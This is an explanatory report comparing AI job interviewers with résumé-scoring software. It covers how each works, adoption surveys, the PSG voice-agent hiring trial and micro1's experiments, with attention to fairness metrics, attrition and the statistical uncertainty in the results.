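# AI job interviews compared with résumé scoring: fairness, gaming and accountability

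## How résumé scoring and AI interviewing work

Employers use software to advertise vacancies, search for candidates, sort applications and schedule interviews. Two kinds of tool directly affect which applicants advance. A résumé scorer ranks or filters applicants based on the documents they submit, without asking them anything. An AI interviewer uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to question applicants by voice, video or text and respond to their answers.

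Résumé scoring is much older than AI interviewing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 representative works, traces its modern form to search and recommendation software from 2006. AI interviewers took off only in 2024, according to the job hunters, recruiters and technology companies in The Star's *Welcome to your job interview. Your interviewer is AI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times report. This was partly because applicants had begun using AI to write résumés and cover letters and to apply for many more jobs, and recruiters could not talk to everyone who looked plausible on paper.

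### The résumé scorer

Joanne Pruitt, an invented applicant, applies to a parcel company to be a dispatch supervisor. The requirements in the job description are three years in logistics, experience running a shift, familiarity with route-planning software, and weekend availability. She uploads a two-page résumé.

The scorer first parses the file by extracting the text and sorting it into fields for employers, job titles, dates, skills and qualifications. The parser may scramble the order of the text in a two-column layout, or it may drop a job if it fails to recognise the title.

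The software then compares the résumé with the job description. The simplest matchers look for the same words in both, so if Pruitt wrote "scheduled 40 vans a day" and the job description has "route planning", they find no match. Newer ones convert each text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and measure the distance between the lists. Others ask a language model to grade the résumé against each requirement. Zhao and Wei point out that working products keep keyword search, hard filters and human review, and add the newer models to them.

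The scorer combines the matches into a number. Suppose the parcel company gives 40 points for logistics experience, 30 for running a shift, 20 for the software and 10 for weekends. Pruitt gets 40, 20, 5 and 0, a total of 65. She works weekends but did not think to put that on her résumé.

Whether a score of 65 is enough depends on how the system is set up. If the cut-off is 70, she is rejected. If the system ranks candidates, her chances depend on everyone else's scores. Employers in Britain now receive 141 applications for each graduate role, according to the Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026), a membership body for organisations that recruit students. If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 141, the candidate ranked twenty-first is effectively rejected.

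### The AI interviewer

Now suppose the company invites Pruitt to talk to a voice agent. Beforehand, a recruiter or the software has turned the job description into a question plan and scoring criteria. If the company asks all applicants the same core questions and scores them against the same criteria, this is a structured interview, whether a person or software conducts it.

During the call, speech recognition converts each of the applicant's answers to text. The language model receives that text along with the interview plan and the conversation so far, and produces either the next planned question or an adaptive follow-up, which is a question based on what the applicant has just said. Speech synthesis then reads the question aloud. At the end, the system has a transcript and usually a recording. A scoring step grades the transcript against the criteria, and a recruiter gets a report with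 the grades, a summary and perhaps some quoted answers. Speech recognition errors, which are more common for some speakers than for others, carry over into the follow-up questions and the grades.

Commercial sellers rarely publish these details. In *Beyond the Resumé*, Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) released the code for their own AI interviewer, which works by text chat and so leaves out the speech steps. One language-model component asks the questions and another grades the applicant. The grader uses a rubric, a grid that describes low, medium and high ability on each criterion. It first reads the résumé and assigns a probability to each level, then revises the probabilities after every answer and records why. In one case, the résumé listed a fraud-detection model as deployed, but the applicant explained that it never went live because of a compliance restructure, which a résumé scorer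 would not have found out. The grader withdrew that piece of evidence without counting it against the applicant's ability.

The size of each revision is half the sum of the absolute changes in the grader's probabilities, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. For example, after reading Pruitt's résumé, the grader might put her shift leadership at 20% low, 50% medium and 30% high. If she then admits that she ran a shift only when her manager was away, and the grader changes these to 50%, 40% and 10%, the revision is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. Across 180 simulated interviews, Stuart and colleagues found an average revision of 0.062 after the first answer and 0.021 after the twelfth, so later questions changed the grades less.

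Grades can settle on the wrong values, so the researchers tested them by having a language model play applicants whose true ability profile was fixed in advance, one of six for each occupation. After twelve answers, the system identified the right profile 76.1% of the time, against 16.7% from the résumé alone. The researchers had paired every résumé with all six profiles, so a guess from the résumé could be right only one time in six, and the gap doesn't show how informative résumés usually are. The result does show that the questions drew out information the grader could use, at least when the same model, GPT-5, played the applicant, the interviewer and the grader.

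The researchers tested two versions of the grader. One graded all the evidence afresh after each answer, while the other also received its own previous grades. They then inserted answers that should not have affected the grades, such as self-aggrandising remarks or repetitions of earlier points. The version without its previous grades kept its grades steady in 2% of the self-aggrandising cases and none of the repetitions, compared with 100% and 87% for the version that had them. An employer comparing two AI interviewers would not see this difference in the conversation itself.

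### Conducting, scoring and deciding

"AI interview" can mean that AI conducts the interview, scores it, decides what happens to the applicant, or does any combination of these.

| Arrangement | Who or what asks | Who or what scores | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé scorer with a ranked list | Nobody | Software | Recruiter |
| Résumé scorer with an automatic cut-off | Nobody | Software | Software, at the employer's threshold |
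| One-way interview that a recruiter watches | Fixed questions on a screen | Recruiter | Recruiter |
| One-way interview with automatic scoring | Fixed questions on a screen | Software | Recruiter or threshold |
| AI interviewer that supplies a transcript | AI | Recruiter | Recruiter |
| AI interviewer with scores and a cut-off | AI | Software | Software, at the employer's threshold |

The recruitment firm PSG, for example, ran a large trial in which a voice agent conducted interviews and human recruiters made the decisions.

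In a one-way interview, the applicant records answers to fixed questions, and neither a person nor a machine responds. This differs greatly from a live conversation, yet sellers often use the same name for both. *AI Interviewers* (Abinayasree C, 2026), a guide from the hiring-software company Glider AI, defines an AI interviewer as anything that conducts or scores all or part of an interview with no human present. That covers everything from an algorithm that grades recordings to an agent that asks follow-up questions. We may learn very little about one format from a study of the other.

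Zhao and Wei's coding scheme classifies systems by whether the software only recommends, leaves the final choice to a person, decides automatically at an intermediate stage, or makes the final choice itself. None of the works they coded established that software could safely make the final choice. But most applicants leave at the intermediate stage, so a company whose software makes nearly all of its rejections can still truthfully claim that people make all of its hiring decisions.

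### What changes when software asks questions

The largest difference is that an interview produces new information. A résumé scorer can use only what Pruitt chose to write down, while an interviewer can also ask about weekends. It is an empirical question whether the extra information predicts who will do the job well or merely who talks well to a machine.

An AI interview also takes up the applicant's time, while résumé scoring takes none beyond the application itself. Jennifer Dunn, a marketing professional in the New York Times report, spent 20 minutes on the phone with an AI recruiter named Alex. It could not answer most of her questions about the job, and she hung up before the end. Another applicant, Emily Robertson-Yeingst, spent almost an hour with an AI named Eve and never heard back. Some applicants who are invited to an interview will not start or finish it. This loss, called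 attrition, hardly arises with a résumé scorer, but it can decide the outcome of an interview stage before any scoring happens.

A résumé may reveal a good deal about an applicant through a name, a graduation year or an address, but an AI interview can also reveal an accent, a stammer or a face. Robertson-Yeingst had to keep her camera on, though Eve appeared only as a small grey box. Propel Impact, a Vancouver non-profit that used an AI interviewer to screen 500 applicants for a fellowship, sent the recordings to the financial firms that would host the fellows. This spared applicants several further interviews, but it also meant that the firms all saw the same performance.

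Adaptive follow-ups create a problem that résumé scoring does not have, because two applicants may answer different questions, and one may get a second chance to supply a missing detail while the other does not. However, the transcript preserves the questions and answers for a reviewer to check. Stuart and colleagues' system also logs every grade change. This log helps, but a language model's written reason for a grade may not describe what produced it.

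### Measuring unequal outcomes

Tests of résumé scoring and AI interviewing often use the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who move forward. If 200 women and 200 men apply and 60 women and 80 men advance, the selection rates are 30% for women and 40% for men.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, here 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. New York City's bias audit law requires a version of this calculation. A low ratio indicates a difference in outcomes but does not identify its cause. For an interview stage, the ratio also depends on whether people who dropped out count as applicants.

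A correspondence audit submits matched applications that differ only in a signal, such as a name, and compares the results. This is easy with résumés because a researcher can change the name and leave every other word alone. Keeping applicants matched is harder in a live interview, because two identical applicants may get different questions from the first adaptive follow-up onward.

### How many employers use each

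Nobody keeps a count of these tools, and most of the surveys come from firms with something to sell. Two American surveys roughly agree on how many employers use AI anywhere in recruiting. SHRM, a membership body for HR professionals that also sells training, found in December 2025 that 27% of organisations did, with résumé parsing and candidate matching among the uses. iHire (2025), an online recruiting company, surveyed 529 employers and found that 25.9% did, up from 14.7% a year earlier. Surveys with much higher figures tend to ask broader questions. The *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) from Hirevue, which sells an AI interviewer, found that 77% of HR leaders use AI weekly or daily, but that includes any use at work.

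Only one of these surveys separates the two tools. In August 2025, Resume.org, a résumé-building platform, polled 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reports that 57% of companies used AI in hiring. Of those, 79% used it to review résumés and 34% used it in interviews, and half of the companies in the interview group let AI conduct them. That means about 45% of all companies used AI to review résumés and about 10% let it conduct interviews. The 57% is twice SHRM's figure, so the ratio between the two uses is probably more reliable than either percentage. TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests, found that 21% of US organisations used generative AI to conduct at least the first interview, according to Mearian (2025) in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*. Together, these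 figures suggest that a tenth to a fifth of American employers used AI to conduct interviews in 2025.

ISE's *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* found that 94% of British student employers who screened CVs did it entirely by hand, 5% used both people and software, 2% used fixed automatic rules, and none left it to AI. Software played a larger part in one-way video interviews, which 52% of the 124 employers used. Of those users, 21% combined people and software, 3% relied on fixed rules and 3% relied on AI alone. Trinity College Dublin reports that 60% of employers in a 2026 early-careers survey in Ireland still used no AI in recruitment.

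Applicants report far higher numbers than employers do. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, surveyed 1,200 US job seekers for *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), and 63% said an AI had interviewed them, up 13 points in six months. The same survey found 47% in the UK, according to HR Grapevine's *'Making a bad system worse'* (2026), and 36% in Ireland, according to Irish Tech News' *AI interviews in Ireland are failing candidates*. These figures don't necessarily contradict the employer surveys, because one person applies to many companies and is counted if even one of them used an AI interviewer. Big companies also attract many of the applications and are more likely to use AI. SHRM found that 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used it in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Some respondents may also have been thinking of one-way interviews.

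The surveys are nearly useless for establishing whether people or AI decide which applicants advance. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey by Resume Genius, another résumé-building company, in which 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject people with limited human review, and 19% said it screened out some applicants under rules that humans had set. Yet WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. That figure comes from *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), an online poll of 1,000 US HR employees by MyPerfectResume, also a résumé-building company. Wording may explain part of the gap, since a rule that rejects everyone without a driving licence could count as automatic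 rejection in one survey and as a human decision in the other. But even combined, Resume Genius's two groups make up at most 25% of its respondents, far below 65%.

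## A trial that replaced human interviewers with a voice agent

PSG Global Solutions recruits call-centre workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. From March to June 2025 it took part in a field experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian of the University of Chicago and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that PSG received 70,884 applications in those three months for entry-level customer service jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month.

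### How the trial worked

PSG does very little screening before the interview. It interviews every eligible person who walks into one of its offices. Online applicants get a score for how much detail they put in the form, and software drops those below a threshold. About 95% of the applications (67,056) were eligible and were randomly assigned. PSG set an uneven split, which sent 40,103 to the AI interviewer and 13,557 to human interviewers, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

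The trial therefore compares two kinds of interviewer among people who nearly all got an interview. PSG judged no group in the trial on résumés alone, so the results cannot show whether an AI interview picks better workers than a résumé scorer does. Two other trials come closer to making that comparison.

Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics. It began with practical matters such as commuting and shift work, then moved on to career goals, work history and education. Both types of interviewer could tailor their follow-up questions. The voice agent opened each call by saying that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decided whether the applicant was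 good enough for an offer.

Another difference between the two conditions was that recruiters evaluated the applicants they had interviewed themselves, but had never spoken to the applicants the AI interviewed. They also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. If recruiters are more generous towards people they haven't met, or towards interviews they didn't conduct, offers would rise even if the AI asked no better questions. Another group in which recruiters judged their colleagues' interviews would have helped to separate these explanations.

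Jabarian has ties to PSG. According to the paper's disclosure, the company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, and neither author had a conflict of interest during the study. On 1 August 2025, after the study ended and 17 days before the date on the paper, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position as PSG's Chief AI Economist and renewed his research partnership with the company for five years. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, a page from Jabarian's business school, presents the trial as the first of many studies with PSG. The preregistration is dated 7 March 2025, the day the trial began. The researchers kept to their registered plan of analysing every application they had randomised, which left them less room to pick a flattering comparison.

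### Offers, starts and retention

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications randomised | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) |
| Still employed after one month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) |
| Accepted an offer | 1,104 | 3,604 |
| Started, among those who accepted | 68.75% | 73.14% |
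| Still employed after one month, among those who accepted | 56.52% | 60.07% |

Of every 1,000 applicants PSG assigned to a human interviewer, 87 received an offer, compared with 97 of every 1,000 assigned to the AI. Most accounts of the trial lead with this difference, stated as a 12% increase. Allowing for chance, the difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 extra offers per 1,000 applicants.

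Job starts rose by 18% and one-month retention by 17%, again among everyone randomised. CXR's *When AI Becomes a Labor Market Actor* (2026), which summarises a later version of the study, reports a retention gain of 18%. Among applicants who accepted an offer, the AI group was about 6% more likely to start the job and about 6% more likely to still be in it a month later.

The retention figures count people still employed after a month as a share of all applicants, or of all who accepted an offer, so they rise when more people start work. The AI interviews led to more offers, and more of the people who accepted started work. Among those who started, about 82% of both groups were still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* applies the 6% gain to people who had accepted an offer and started the job, but that group shows no gain.

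Even so, equal retention is a good result for the AI. If recruiters had lowered their standards, the additional hires might have quit sooner or lost their jobs more often. In both groups, 59% of those who left did so voluntarily. But one month is a short test in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave each year.

The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds evidence on the productivity of hired workers and finds no decline. Zhao and Wei explain in their review that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. The differences in those records were neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter economically. This makes a serious drop in performance less likely, but it is weaker evidence than the offer result, which covers everyone.

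PSG's recruiters had expected worse results. In a survey after the trial, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, 48% predicted lower retention, and only 15% thought the AI would lead to more offers.

PSG's clients continuously needed workers, and its recruiters judged whether each applicant met a standard, so one person's offer did not have to come at another's expense. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not make 12% more offers in the same way, and a better interview could only change who got the jobs.

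The job also suits AI voice interviews unusually well, because call-centre staff talk to strangers by phone in English, and most applicants were interviewed by phone in English. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. The trial offers little guidance on hiring an engineer or a head of finance.

### Why offers rose

The revised paper attributes the gains to "controlled variance". When many recruiters conduct interviews, one may ask about night shifts and another may forget, so some of the differences between their reports come from the recruiters rather than the applicants. An AI interviewer varies less in what it covers but can still follow up on individual answers.

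The researchers tested this using transcripts from 34,109 applications. A language model labelled who was speaking and removed personal details. It then counted how many of the guide's 14 topics each interview covered. A topic counted only if the interviewer explicitly raised it and the applicant's reply contained at least three content words and a keyword from a list for that topic. The model also classified each interview, for example as comprehensive, disengaged or cut short. Standard text-analysis software measured features of the applicants' language, such as vocabulary richness.

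When humans conducted the interviews, job offers were more common after comprehensive interviews and those with more back-and-forth exchanges, a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. Offers were less common when applicants asked more questions or used more short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm".

The AI interviews covered 6.78 topics on average, compared with 5.53 for human recruiters. Half of the AI interviews reached ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. The AI interviews also had more of the language features associated with offers and fewer of those associated with rejections. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about the January 2026 version, reports that the order of topics was more consistent in the AI interviews. The correlation in topic order was 0.53 for the AI and 0.33 for humans, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

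The link between topics and offers may exist partly because interviews end early when an applicant fails a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. Human recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early for this reason, and the AI ended about 7%. Such interviews cover few topics and rarely lead to an offer, but the missing topics did not cause the rejection. Once the researchers accounted for test scores, the recruiter and other factors, the number of topics was no longer a statistically significant predictor of offers. A comprehensive interview still was, raising the chance of an offer by 9.5 percentage points.

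The standard for "hiring-relevant" information also came from the recruiters. It means information that they reward, and they might reward a large vocabulary whether or not it helps on the phone. Similarly, fewer questions from applicants may look good to a recruiter but could mean that applicants learned less about the job. The retention and productivity results make it less likely that recruiters were rewarding the wrong things, but those results do not test any single feature.

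### Refusals, faults and reported discrimination

In 5% of the transcribed AI interviews, the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. In another 7%, the voice agent had a technical failure. These figures exclude ordinary telephone faults, which affected about a tenth of interviews in both groups.

The offer rates count everyone PSG assigned to the AI, including people who hung up, so they already include these losses. The AI group still had a higher offer rate. But an average gain doesn't help an applicant whose interview crashes. If refusals or crashes are more common in one group of applicants, they will lower that group's selection rate.

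PSG also sent a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 2,764 completed it. Applicants in the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the company and rated the fairness of their interviews similarly, but they found the AI interviews less natural.

Asked in a survey whether the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, 3.30% of the AI group said yes, compared with 5.98% of the human group. The difference is statistically significant but based on few reports of discrimination, 62 in the AI group and 22 in the human group, and 86% of the survey's recipients did not complete it. The paper lists the group totals as 1,818 and 346, but its percentages match totals of 1,880 and 368, so the listed totals probably leave out the people who reported discrimination.

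The question also measures what applicants felt. An applicant might feel fairly treated by a friendly voice agent and still lose out when a recruiter reads the transcript, or might blame a rude recruiter who treated everyone the same. To find out whether women and men fared differently, we would need to compare their selection rates under each type of interviewer.

### How recruiters used the interviews

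Recruiters scored each interview from 1 to 3. The scores for walk-in applicants are the best evidence because recruiters did not have to log scores for remote applicants. AI interviews averaged 2.01, compared with 1.90 for interviews the recruiters conducted themselves. The difference came from fewer 1s and more 2s, while the share of 3s barely changed. Of the 61 recruiters who handled at least 25 applications with each kind of interview, 69% made offers at a higher rate after AI interviews, so the advantage was not limited to a few recruiters.

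Yet recruiters relied less on those higher scores. When recruiters conducted the interviews, an interview score higher by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread in scores, was associated with a 9.1 percentage point higher chance of an offer. For AI interviews, the figure was 4.4 points. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test, for which the figure rose from 10.8 points to 13.6. With controls for the recruiter, the job and other factors, the drop for interviews was smaller, from 10.0 points to 7.1.

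Recruiters relied more on the test, although they might have been expected to rely more on the AI interviews if those contain more useful information. They may have undervalued a good source because they did not trust it, or they may have lacked something that comes only from talking to a person and used the test to make up for it. The shift was concentrated among recruiters who said that interviews mattered more to them than tests, which is consistent with either explanation.

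Human review also slowed hiring, because the AI's interviews had to wait for a recruiter. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from application to the first interview attempt was 0.32 days with the AI, which was available at any hour, and 0.51 days with a human. The time from that attempt to an offer was 6.69 days with the AI and 2.58 days with a human. Overall, the median hire took 22 days with an AI interviewer and 19 with a human one.

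The savings depend heavily on wages. The researchers' stylised estimates put a human interview at $2.48 in a low-wage market such as the Philippines and an AI interview at $1.30, $2.06 or $3.03, depending on the seller. At the lowest AI price, an employer there saves $1.18 per interview and needs about 8,475 interviews to recover a $10,000 set-up fee. At the highest price, the employer never recovers the fee because each AI interview costs more than a human one. In a high-wage market, where a human interview costs $6.37, the cheapest AI breaks even after 1,972 interviews. These estimates exclude the extra time recruiters may need to review interviews they did not conduct.

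### Who chose the AI

Of the 13,079 applicants who had a choice and made one, 10,255 (78%) picked the AI. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among people who walked into an office.

Some of the 78% may have chosen the AI for reasons other than preferring to talk to a machine. It could start the interview immediately, while a human recruiter might not be free until later. The way PSG offered the choice may also have influenced applicants. If remote applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the voice agent called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Human recruiters asked walk-in applicants. Among survey respondents who had a choice and expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer.

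Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the later tests. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.54 out of 100 in analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.77 for those who chose a human. Jabarian and Henkel call this negative sorting, meaning that weaker applicants were more likely to choose the AI.

Some of the gap may have another cause. Applicants took the tests after the interview, so anyone who dropped out in between has no score. Among applicants who were assigned an interviewer, those given the AI scored 0.09 points lower in language than those given a human, which is more than a third of the 0.23-point gap among those who chose. When the researchers compared people who chose an interviewer with people assigned the same kind, three of the four differences in test scores lost statistical significance after controls. Applicants' choices probably did sort them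 by test score, but only weakly.

### When employers read the choice as a signal

Even a weak pattern could tempt an employer to treat the choice as information about the applicant. Imagine 100 strong applicants and 100 weak ones, and suppose that 70 of the strong and 86 of the weak choose the AI. Overall, 78% choose it, as in the trial. An employer who knows this pattern can infer that 70 of the 156 people who chose the AI are strong, or 45%, compared with 30 of the 44 who chose a human, or 68%. Two applicants who give equally good interviews would then have different chances of an offer. (The numbers are invented, and probably exaggerate the difference between the groups.)

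Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, an economist at Florida State University, model this problem in *Choice as Signal*, using data from the PSG trial. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes their three scenarios. In all three, they assume that applicants pick the interviewer they expect to make them look better.

In the first case, employers do not account for which interviewer an applicant chose, so applicants benefit from picking the more favourable one. Employers hire more people, including more who are a poor match, so workers gain and employers lose.

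In the second case, employers take the choice into account but applicants don't know this. Employers hire more accurately and high-ability applicants benefit. Low-ability applicants do worse, because they give away information about themselves without realising it.

In the third, both sides know that the choice of interviewer counts. Some weaker applicants now have a reason to pick the interviewer that stronger applicants prefer, which should make the choice a less informative signal. Employers and high-ability applicants still gain slightly, and low-ability applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

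The model measures workers' welfare by whether they get jobs, so it leaves out the value of avoiding an interview they would hate. Its results also depend on why applicants choose one interviewer over the other. Innovative Human Capital, a commentary on the model, suggests that strong applicants may want an accurate interviewer while weak ones may prefer one that hides their shortcomings. If so, the weaker applicants who chose PSG's AI must have expected it to be less accurate than a human interviewer, although the paper on the trial argues that the AI drew out better information. If they chose it because it could call them that evening, an employer can infer much less about their ability from the choice.

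PSG's trial did not test an employer that deliberately uses an applicant's choice of interviewer as a signal. Recruiters knew whether walk-in applicants had chosen the AI or been assigned to it, but they could not tell for remote applicants. Chicago Booth suggests that policies to protect weaker applicants might limit how employers use data on these choices, or require employers to assign interviewers arbitrarily. In the researchers' simulations, combining human and AI screening produced the best overall results.

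## Two trials that added an AI interview to résumé screening

Ada Aka, Emil Palikot, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani ran two experiments at micro1, a company that vets engineers and other specialists. Both included a comparison with résumé scoring, which the PSG trial lacked. Recruiters drew up shortlists using either résumés alone or résumés and the results of an AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing how recruiters had picked them.

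Two of the four researchers have a stake in the result. Ansari founded micro1, which reached a valuation of $500 million in 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *micro1 founder Ali Ansari on AI and human intelligence* (2025). Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari, who all list micro1 as an affiliation, describe how its AI interviewer, Zara, works in *Zara* (2025). The interviewer ran mainly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Applicants can practise beforehand, ask for clarification during the interview, and retake it after 30 days if they fail. In the experiments, the interview took 30 to 40 minutes and produced a report grading the applicant on each required skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior.

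### What recruiters gained from the AI's report

The report experiment tested whether the AI's report helps recruiters choose. It covered 1,108 applicants for front-end, quality assurance, data and machine-learning engineering jobs. Within each job, the researchers randomly split the applicants into two groups. Recruiters saw only résumés for one group, and résumés plus AI reports for the other. All the applicants had already completed the AI interview, so attrition could not create a difference between the groups.

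Recruiters shortlisted 140 people. The hiring manager, who received each finalist's résumé but not the AI report, passed 29% of the finalists chosen from résumés alone and about 46% of those chosen with the report. These rates count no-shows as failures.

The report changed whom the recruiters picked. Micro1's résumé scorer uses keywords to give each application a score out of 100. Finalists chosen from résumés alone averaged 92, while those chosen with the report averaged 5 to 6 points lower. But the AI had rated about 48% of the finalists chosen with the report as Mid-level or better on every skill, compared with 23% of those chosen from résumés alone. The hiring manager passed about 54% of these skilled finalists in both groups, so the report seems to have helped by putting more of them on the shortlist.

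### Two routes to the same job

The other experiment, called the pipeline experiment, put the AI interview into a live search for a junior front-end engineer. The job required React, JavaScript and CSS, standard tools for building websites. The researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to two groups. They sent 8,957 straight to a recruiter and invited the other 25,536 to an AI interview first. They made the interview group larger because they expected many people to drop out.

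Recruiters on the AI route saw the résumé, its score, the AI report and a label showing whether the applicant had met a fixed threshold. They could ignore the label. Recruiters on each route shortlisted 35 people because the hiring manager had that many interview slots. Twelve finalists from the résumé route passed, compared with 19 from the AI route.

| | Report experiment | Pipeline experiment |
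|---|---|---|
| Finalists, both groups | 140 | 70 |
| Passed, résumé group | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Difference in favour of the AI group (standard error) | 17.5 points (8.5) | 20.0 points (11.8) |
| Permutation p-value | 0.034 | 0.149 |
| Adjusted difference (standard error) | 28.7 points (6.2) | 26.2 points (11.7) |
| Permutation p-value, adjusted | 0.0006 | 0.031 |

### How much seven people can show

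The experiment had 34,493 applicants, but its main result is based on 70 finalists and a difference of seven people. Each finalist counts for almost 3 percentage points. Going by the standard error, the true difference could plausibly lie between 3 points in favour of résumés and 43 points in favour of the AI interview. For the report experiment, the range is about 1 to 34 points in favour of the AI report.

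The researchers also ran permutation tests. They kept each finalist's result, shuffled the group labels 5,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. This happened in about 3% of shuffles in the report experiment and 15% in the pipeline experiment. The test is especially useful for the report experiment because its standard errors are clustered by job, and four clusters are too few for a reliable estimate.

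Excluding people who missed the final interview increases the differences to 20.4 and 24.9 points. The p-value for the pipeline experiment falls to 0.083, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. But both experiments found a gain, and a rough pooled estimate, weighted by precision, is about 18 points with a standard error of about 7. Some benefit is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The differences are larger after adjustment, which compares finalists who had applied for the same job and had similar résumé scores, ages and genders. Adjustment can correct for chance differences between groups, such as those within the four jobs of the report experiment. However, it also raises the estimate because recruiters with the AI report chose people with weaker résumés who still passed more often. Choosing such people is part of the report's effect, so the unadjusted figures are better for an employer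 who wants to know how many more finalists will pass.

None of these calculations accounts for differences between recruiters. In the report experiment, each recruiter saw applicants from only one group. If only a few recruiters took part and the better judges happened to have the AI reports, the pass rates would differ even if the reports were useless, and shuffling the finalists would not reveal the problem.

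Group size could also have affected the result of the pipeline experiment, because the best 35 people in a large group tend to be better than the best 35 in a small one. In the researchers' simulations, this advantage was 4.5 points if applicants' quality followed a bell curve, and zero if it followed their actual résumé scores, since far more than 35 people on each route tied for the top score. But recruiters on the AI route passed over anyone who had not completed the interview. That left them 6,403 people to choose from, fewer than on the résumé route, so group size probably explains little of the gain.

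Publicity for the pipeline experiment has been less careful. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) gave pass rates of 53.12% and 28.57%, a gap of almost 25 percentage points, with no margin of error. micro1's *Better Together* (2025) gives the later rates of 54% and 34% but claims that the AI route needs 44% fewer human interviews to find each hirable applicant, when those rates imply 37% fewer.

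### Skills that applicants listed but could not show

The researchers offer two explanations for the gain. One is that the interview tests claims that a résumé scorer cannot check. Applicants in the experiments listed 23 skills on average, and a keyword scorer cannot distinguish someone who has built websites with React from someone who has only listed it.

In the pipeline experiment, the researchers counted a skill as misreported if the job required it, the résumé listed it and the AI graded the applicant as Not Familiar, meaning the applicant answered none of the questions on that skill correctly. About 21% of those who completed the interview misreported at least one of the three skills, 12% at least two, and 7.5% all three. In an audit of 720 earlier micro1 applicants across many roles, about 21% to 22% misreported at least one skill.

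"Misreported" may be too harsh a word for some applicants, because someone who froze, misunderstood the question or was transcribed badly could get the same grade as someone who made the skill up. To check the grades, the researchers hired a senior developer with no ties to micro1 to read 60 transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings. The developer agreed with the AI on 173 of 180 judgements. In the other seven, the AI was more lenient, giving credit that the developer would not have given.

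This is good evidence that the AI could recognise an answer that showed no skill, but weaker evidence about the grades that mattered most for getting shortlisted. The developer judged only whether an applicant had shown the skill at all, while the threshold in the pipeline experiment required at least Mid-level. Nobody outside micro1 checked whether the AI distinguished Junior from Mid-level correctly. Because the developer read transcripts, any speech recognition errors would have misled the developer and the AI in the same way.

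The résumé scorer used for comparison was also crude. In the pipeline experiment, 12.5% of applicants tied for the highest score, 98.75. If the ties were spread evenly, about 1,100 people on the résumé route had the top score and were competing for 35 places. AI-written résumés may make keywords even less informative. A newer scorer that uses a language model to read each résumé might separate some of the tied applicants, but neither experiment tested one, so the results compare AI interviewing with an older form of résumé scoring.

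### Three quarters did not complete the interview

The researchers' other explanation is that the interview changes who remains in the applicant pool. Of the 25,536 people micro1 invited, 19,133 did not complete the interview. At PSG, applicants refused to continue in only 5% of the transcribed AI interviews, but that figure excludes anyone who never started one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Applicants also drop out of one-way interviews.

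Applicants who dropped out looked much like the rest. Each extra year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. A bachelor's degree lowered it by about 2.7 percentage points, and each extra point of résumé score lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. Men were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points less likely to drop out than women. Together, these traits explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

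The gap in completion rates between men and women is small but would affect a bias audit. If it is 1.4 points, about 25.4% of men and 24.0% of women completed the interview, which gives an impact ratio of 0.94 before any answers are scored. The researchers inferred gender from names. Their data did not cover race or disability, so the experiment cannot show whether the interview disproportionately drove away people in some legally protected groups.

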